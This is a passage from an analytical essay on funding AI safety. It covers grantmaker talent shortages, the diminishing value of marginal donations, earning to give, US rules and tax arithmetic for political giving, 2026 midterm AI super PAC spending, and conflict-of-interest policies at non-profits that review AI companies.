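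He added that most of the new staff time on his team would go to strategy and to starting projects, which takes much longer than answering applications. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

This reply still leaves plenty for independent donors to do. A donor who knows an organisation well can fund it while it waits for Coefficient, or help it rely less on Coefficient. But if Coefficient has judged the extra work to be below its bar, the donor needs a reason to think that judgement is wrong.

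The commenter also complained about hiring. Hazell had said that the scarce people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of experience. The commenter replied that if that was true, the advertisement should include it, because otherwise thousands of capable people apply and are turned away. Muehlhauser partly disagreed. He said that generalist roles often suited recent graduates and that he had hired several, but that Coefficient could take on only so many before it needed more managers. Someone else pointed out that the graduates he had named all went to Harvard or Oxford.

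Yet Coefficient had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. As in 2018, the shortage was of particular people.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of public material on hiring and found the same pattern in research. Many fellowships, the usual way into the field, accept fewer than 3% of applicants. They still expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Experienced researchers who could supervise them are scarce, so employers look for people who can already work unsupervised. Generalist vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, few or none of whom meet the employer's requirements. Żurek also suspected a shortage of founders but found no solid evidence of one.

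Much of this evidence comes from interested parties. Muehlhauser was recruiting, and Hazell was about to join another funder. 80,000 Hours, which now recommends grantmaking as a career, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and used to employ the article's author. Żurek warned that the review depended heavily on Coefficient's grantmakers and on MATS. These people know the field's vacancies well, and a funder with plenty of staff would have little reason to advertise so hard. But their estimates of what a hire is worth deserve the same caution as the employer surveys of 2017 and 2018.

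### How much less a dollar buys

More money should lower m, the good that one more dollar does, because funders pay for the best projects first. A simple assumption is that doubling a field's yearly funding, F, halves the value of the next dollar, which makes m proportional to 1/F. F rises from $554 million in 2025 to $1,780 million in 2026, so m falls to 31% of its earlier level. The break-even donation more than triples, so a job that did as much good as $300,000 of marginal donations in 2025 would equal about $960,000 in 2026.

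Grants from Coefficient's technical safety team rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and its staff said the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. Under the halving rule, impact per dollar would have fallen by about 70%.

The team had also tripled its headcount, which may explain the difference. Suppose that m depends on the number of good projects funders have found, N, as well as on their money:

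m = k × N / F

where k is a constant. If N and F both triple, m does not change. New grantmakers raise N by finding projects and helping to start them. An ordinary donor who gives to a well-known charity raises only F. So Coefficient's experience shows that people and money together can grow quickly without much loss, but it is weak evidence about money alone.

It is also the team's judgement of its own recent grants, some of which were less than two years old. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling and conversations with colleagues.

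Money has other uses when people are scarce. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing power for research and on salaries that can compete for top talent. In 2015 Todd doubted that higher pay would attract many more safety researchers, but far more people now have the relevant skills. Coefficient also expects to keep refusing "many proposals, even good ones", so an extra dollar still has some value. The loss of two-thirds is therefore best read as a rough guide for donors who give to the same organisations as the large funders, and those who find neglected projects should lose less.

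### Giving before the money arrives

If a dollar will do less good next year, it is better to give it this year. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and normally donates half his income, made this argument in December 2025, when he was considering giving from his savings too.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives it all now, it gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. The $100,000 he moves forward adds 9% to this year's budget but would add only 1% to next year's. Charities also need time to hire and expand, so early money can help them prepare to use the larger sums well. Coefficient now gives the same reason for spending faster.

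It was reasonable to object that Anthropic might fail, that its employees might support other causes, and that people who become rich often give less than they intended. FTX's collapse had already shown the risk of charities counting on a young company's shares. The listing has resolved only the doubt about whether the shares could be sold.

Another objection was that large funders could even out the difference. If they expect money to be plentiful later, they should spend more of their own now, until a dollar does about as much good in either year. Coefficient's jump to $1 billion moves in this direction and reduces the advantage of giving early.

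Under the halving rule, a donor who waited from 2025 to 2026 needed savings to more than triple to break even. Ordinary investments don't grow that fast, although Anthropic shares may have. The company was valued at around $300 billion to $350 billion when Kaufman wrote, less than a quarter of its value at the listing. The gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between. Waiting could therefore have been right for employees who held their shares, but it was probably a mistake for an engineer with savings in an index fund.

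Much of Kaufman's early window has closed. The rest lasts until Anthropic's employees can give freely, which for many will be in spring 2027, and perhaps somewhat longer while grantmakers catch up. This helps people who already have money to donate, but does little for a student who would need several years to reach a high salary and whose donations would arrive after the new money.

In response to Kaufman, an organiser of a university effective altruism group planned to tell students that direct work would offer many more openings by the time they graduated, and that earning to give would probably lose value. The organiser suggested that the best move might be to found or test organisations that could later use large sums. But people who leave good jobs for organisations that depend on expected donations will suffer most if the donations don't come.

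### Should earning to give be the default?

Some people still thought the movement had neglected earning to give. In 2026 the blogger Celeste, in *have we forgotten about earning to give*, argued that most people who are neither geniuses nor saints can do more good with money than in any other way. Celeste's example was a technology worker in London who spends €45,000 a year. This person can donate €10,000 if they earn €55,000 after tax, €55,000 if they earn €100,000, and €155,000 if they earn €200,000. Donations can grow more than fivefold when take-home pay less than doubles, because living costs stay the same.

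But a footnote calls AI safety "kind of an exception", because it needs very good people and money cannot simply solve that. Celeste's general case is therefore of little use to someone worried about AI.

Nottingham, in *a rapid response to celeste re e2g*, argued against the default itself. Nottingham argued that Anthropic's employees would soon have billions to give, so an ordinary earner's donations would matter less. Nottingham also expected AI to replace the technology worker within about two to six years, before they had given more than $100,000 to $300,000. Nottingham thought that people should earn to give only if they were aiming for very large sums, and should otherwise help to steer or prepare for the arrival of powerful AI.

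Celeste found the point about Anthropic's billions convincing, but not the short timeline, and replied that the worker could also fund other people's careers in AI safety.

Nottingham's estimate of two to six years is a guess. Even if it is right, it doesn't clearly favour direct work, because AI can replace junior researchers too. Żurek reports that recent progress is already shifting employers' needs towards senior staff. For someone who already earns a good salary, a short earning life is mainly a reason to donate soon. It is a stronger objection to earning to give for someone who would first need years of training for a lucrative job.

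80,000 Hours takes a middle position. Its article *Earning to give*, as it stood in November 2026, says that some readers should shortlist the path, especially those who suit a high-earning job better than one working directly on a problem. Its review of grantmaking is more positive, and says that for people well suited to the work, it may be the best way to have a social impact. But even entry-level posts are hard to get, according to the review. One way in, it suggests, is to assess charities informally and publish the reasoning, as Michael Dickens does by writing in detail about where he donates his own money.

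## Giving to political work and to groups that scrutinise AI companies

The case for independent donors is strongest where the largest funders face legal limits, which in AI safety mostly means in politics. In the United States, a 501(c)(3) organisation, or ordinary charity, can receive tax-deductible gifts, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as electoral work is not its main purpose. Gifts to it are not deductible. A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money to influence elections. A super PAC gives nothing to candidates but buys its own advertising for or against them.

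This is roughly what each kind of donor can fund, with the federal limits for 2025–2026:

| Recipient | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes, deductible |
| 501(c)(4) | Non-partisan work only | Rarely | No limit, not deductible |
| Federal candidate | No | No | $3,500 per election |
| Ordinary PAC | No | No | $5,000 a year |
| National party committee | No | No | $44,300 a year |
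| Super PAC | No | No | No limit |

The dollar limits come from the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The FEC adjusts the candidate and party limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, so they will probably rise in 2027. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give to candidates, parties and PACs, which rules out most engineers in London and those in California on work visas.

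A foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) must also monitor how the recipient spends the money, and many foundations avoid such grants for this reason. Donor-advised funds create a similar problem for individuals, who cannot take their money back once they have put it in. Dickens (2025) explained in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that most of his charitable money was in such a fund and could not go to political groups.

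### Why small gifts to candidates matter

A billionaire and a software engineer face the same $3,500 limit on gifts to a candidate for a primary. A candidate who wants to raise $1 million for a primary therefore needs at least 286 donors. Dustin Moskovitz could pay for an entire research institute, but he can be only one of those donors.

Ordinary PACs need many donors for the same reason. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, told Dickens they thought the best opportunities for donors were those that depended on small gifts. The organisation could have plenty of money while its PAC was still short.

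Super PACs are exempt from the limit because of a court case. The usual justification for limiting gifts to candidates is that a large gift could buy favours. SpeechNow, which wanted only to buy its own election advertising, argued that it should be allowed to raise unlimited money. A district court refused to suspend the rules, according to the FEC, but an appeals court sided with the group in 2010. Before that decision, PBS reported, a PAC of this kind could take only $5,000 a year from each person, so it would have needed 2,000 donors to raise the $10 million that one donor can now give.

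Rich donors have gained another way to help candidates. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) noted that the limits on individuals' own gifts did not change. But a person can give $44,300 a year to each of a party's three national committees, and the party can now spend any amount in coordination with its candidates. Small direct gifts still help, though they are somewhat easier to replace than before.

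### The case for moving money from research to advocacy

In 2026 a contributor to the EA Forum argued that donors should give less money to AI safety but give it to more neglected groups, specifically 501(c)(4)s. Research and training organisations were already receiving tens of millions of dollars each. The previous year, Coefficient had given nearly $40 million to MATS and about $37 million to Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The contributor found only one notable Coefficient grant to a 501(c)(4), which was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

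"Less money" refers to tax. If someone gives X to a 501(c)(3), the gift costs them

cost = X − t × (X − f)

where t is the tax rate at which they can deduct it and f is 0.5% of their income. Since 2026, the first 0.5% of income that a person gives away each year has earned no deduction. Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million:

- f is $25,000, which leaves $975,000 to deduct.
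- At the top federal rate for deductions, 35%, the donor saves $341,250.
- The gift therefore costs $658,750.

The donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same personal cost. The 501(c)(4) receives about a third less, so each dollar there has to do more than 1.52 times as much good for the gift to do more good overall. State taxes can raise that figure, and gifts of shares follow different rules.

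The hurdle disappears for gifts that are very small relative to the donor's income. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction, so the two kinds of gift cost the same. This hardly matters for earning to give, because a person who donates 20% of their income loses the deduction on only a fortieth of their donation.

A hurdle of 1.5 would be easy to clear if advocacy were as neglected as the contributor suggested, but their comparison exaggerates the spending gap. They contrasted more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they described as the biggest 501(c)(4) in AI safety. The industry figure covers federal lobbying on every subject by eleven large technology companies, while the other covers a single non-profit. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI alone, which spent $2.99 million,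 about ten times as much as the Action Fund.

Commenters also corrected the count of grants. The contributor had searched Coefficient's database for the word "policy" and found three grants among 158, but one reader pointed out several more of over $1 million each, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The contributor accepted this but thought all the recipients were 501(c)(3)s. Coefficient evidently funds a good deal of policy research, and the remaining gap is in lobbying and campaigning.

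Dickens replied that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than legal form. Several 501(c)(3)s also do advocacy, such as PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. He thought these groups were also short of money because most large funders dislike advocacy. If he is right, the law explains only part of the gap, and a donor can support neglected advocacy without giving up the tax deduction.

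Funders may also have good reasons for caution. The Center for AI Policy, which held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. A former employee blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy, but conceded that the organisation had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Funders worried that weak advocates would use up policymakers' limited time, or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. A donor with little political experience is badly placed to judge these risks. Much lobbying happens in private, so outsiders can't easily tell which groups are good at it.

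Zach Stein-Perlman, who offers advice on AI politics to donors who want to give at least $20,000, has estimated that some gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The contributor who repeated the estimate had not verified it, and neither of them gave a calculation. The estimate might well be right about particular races, but a donor who uses it is relying mainly on one person's judgement.

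### What the 2026 elections changed

By the November 2026 midterm elections, the safety side no longer looked short of money. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a tracker showing that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker and gives a total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that wanted light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger safeguards or opposed the industry's power.

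The two dominant political networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First has separate PACs for supporting Democrats and Republicans, and its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

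These totals leave out much of the industry's political money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network had just over $20 million left after the election. Little of the difference appears in the race totals. The network may have raised less than it planned to spend, and some of the money may have gone on overheads or advertising about issues. The network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. None of these figures include lobbying, so they do not show that safety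 groups have caught up in lobbying.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety.

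That result shows why spending is a poor measure of impact. The good that a campaign gift does is roughly

Δp × (A − B)

where Δp is how much it raises the candidate's chance of winning, A is the value of having that candidate in office, and B is the value of having the opponent. Since Lasher supported similar rules, A − B was probably much smaller than $15 million of spending would suggest. Bores might still have put more effort into AI legislation than Lasher will. He also said that the spending had drawn attention to AI, which is a benefit that the formula leaves out.

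In November Leading the Future lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. It won one fairly close contest in Florida, where it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First spent $857,000 on his Republican opponent. The Democrats Public First backed generally won, but most of its Republicans lost. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups hostile to the AI industry, targeted 11 candidates, counting one senator whom both opposed, and all 11 lost.

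It is hard to credit the money for much of this. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and Gage notes that they flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First's results split almost exactly by party. A group can also raise its success rate by backing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A donor should ask how a group did in close races before crediting it with a high success rate.

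### Disclosure, backlash and Anthropic's money

Candidates and PACs report their donors to the FEC, and anyone can look up the larger gifts. This might trouble someone who hopes to work in government under either party. A 501(c)(4) usually doesn't have to name its donors, even when it spends money on elections, so critics such as Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), call this "dark money". The privacy suits donors, but it also makes it hard for them to see who else is giving.

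The source of the money can hurt the candidate too. In South Carolina, the winning Senate candidate called her industry-backed opponent "Data Center Darline". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies' money. Guardrails Alliance openly aims to make AI money a political liability. If it succeeds, donations from safety-minded AI researchers could hurt the candidates they admire.

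That matters because so much of the safety side's money is linked to Anthropic. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, Bloomberg reported. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, with Anthropic's share still at $20 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Gage puts Anthropic's later total at $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, Baeza Garcia reported in July (*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

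Money on this scale could quickly close the gap in uncapped giving. An engineer's $10,000 adds very little to a network that has raised $80 million. The gap in capped giving is harder to close, but if a tenth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees each gave one candidate $3,500, that candidate would receive almost $1.9 million. By March 2026 its employees had given $401,250, equivalent to about 115 maximum gifts, to campaigns supporting four candidates, including Bores, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The best-known champions of AI safety may therefore need new donors less than an obscure candidate in a close primary does.

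### When AI company staff fund the groups that judge AI companies

Some non-profits test AI companies' models, review their safety claims or report on them. If employees of those companies fund them, the non-profits may hesitate to criticise the companies. These donors also own shares in the companies, so a damaging report could make the donors poorer.

Donations from an AI company's employees can cause trouble even if nobody applies pressure. Donors might prefer groups that share their view of the company, and those groups would grow faster than its critics. The public might also stop believing even a group that remains impartial. Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for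 the kind of non-profit that might do these reviews.

Non-profits have responded in different ways, according to Transformer:

- METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it has generally been stricter than this in practice and has turned donations down.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses corporate money from developers of the most advanced AI and, for now, personal gifts from their employees. It publishes Transformer.
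- Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

Tarbell has the clearest rule. METR's written policy would seem to allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, although its usual practice may not. Neither stated policy settles whether the non-profit can take an employee's money through a large fund. That route may become common if Anthropic's staff give through Coefficient or Longview. It makes direct pressure less likely, but the non-profit still depends on AI wealth.

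Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has publicly made a more serious accusation, that Coefficient will not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does have close ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, a Coefficient co-founder, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A pause in AI development would hurt Anthropic's business, so a donor who holds Anthropic shares has a reason to dislike the idea.

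But these connections do not show why Coefficient made its decision. A funder with no link to Anthropic might also reject PauseAI US because it thinks a pause is unachievable or protests are ineffective. Even Dickens, who has supported the organisation, does not expect its plan to work, though he considers it the least bad one available. He found good evidence that nationwide protests help, but no good evidence that small ones do. Coefficient has also publicly asked other donors to correct its blind spots, which a funder trying to keep money from Anthropic's critics would be unlikely to do. The accusation may still be true, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

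There is also a case for taking the employees' money. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's staff used their wealth to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than almost anyone. A small non-profit that refuses all such gifts may protect its reputation but be unable to hire the people it needs for a competent review.

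### What money from outside the industry can do

An independent donor is most useful to groups that turn down money from the AI industry, or whose criticism makes the industry's donors reluctant to offer it. The donor does not have to agree with every such group. For example, a gift might help METR remain impartial, while a similar gift to PauseAI US might help it campaign against the companies METR evaluates. A donor should still check whether a group needs more money, since Coefficient can also fund non-profits that refuse gifts from AI companies.

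Political giving is also easier to justify for outside donors than for Anthropic employees who can still use the company's match. The match can quadruple an employee's gift to a charity but does not apply to political gifts. For these employees, a dollar given to political work must therefore do at least four times as much good as a dollar received by a charity, before counting any tax saving. For the donor in the earlier example, who has no match, the figure is about 1.5 times. The match should push much of the new Anthropic money towards research and other charitable work, even if its owners care about politics.

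Engineers at Google or Meta also work for AI developers, so Tarbell's policy would probably exclude them too. Dream NYC, a political group allied with Public First, draws on staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Voters may see a trader's money as little better than an AI researcher's, but a trader is less likely to have a personal stake in how regulators treat a particular AI company.

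Because the law limits how much each person can give a candidate, candidates need many donors more than they need rich ones. Someone who gives the maximum to five candidates, for both the primary and the general election, spends $35,000 over two years. A safety researcher who earns much less could still give the maximum to one candidate, which is $7,000. The limit gives many people a reason to donate, but hardly anyone a reason to leave direct work for a better-paid job.
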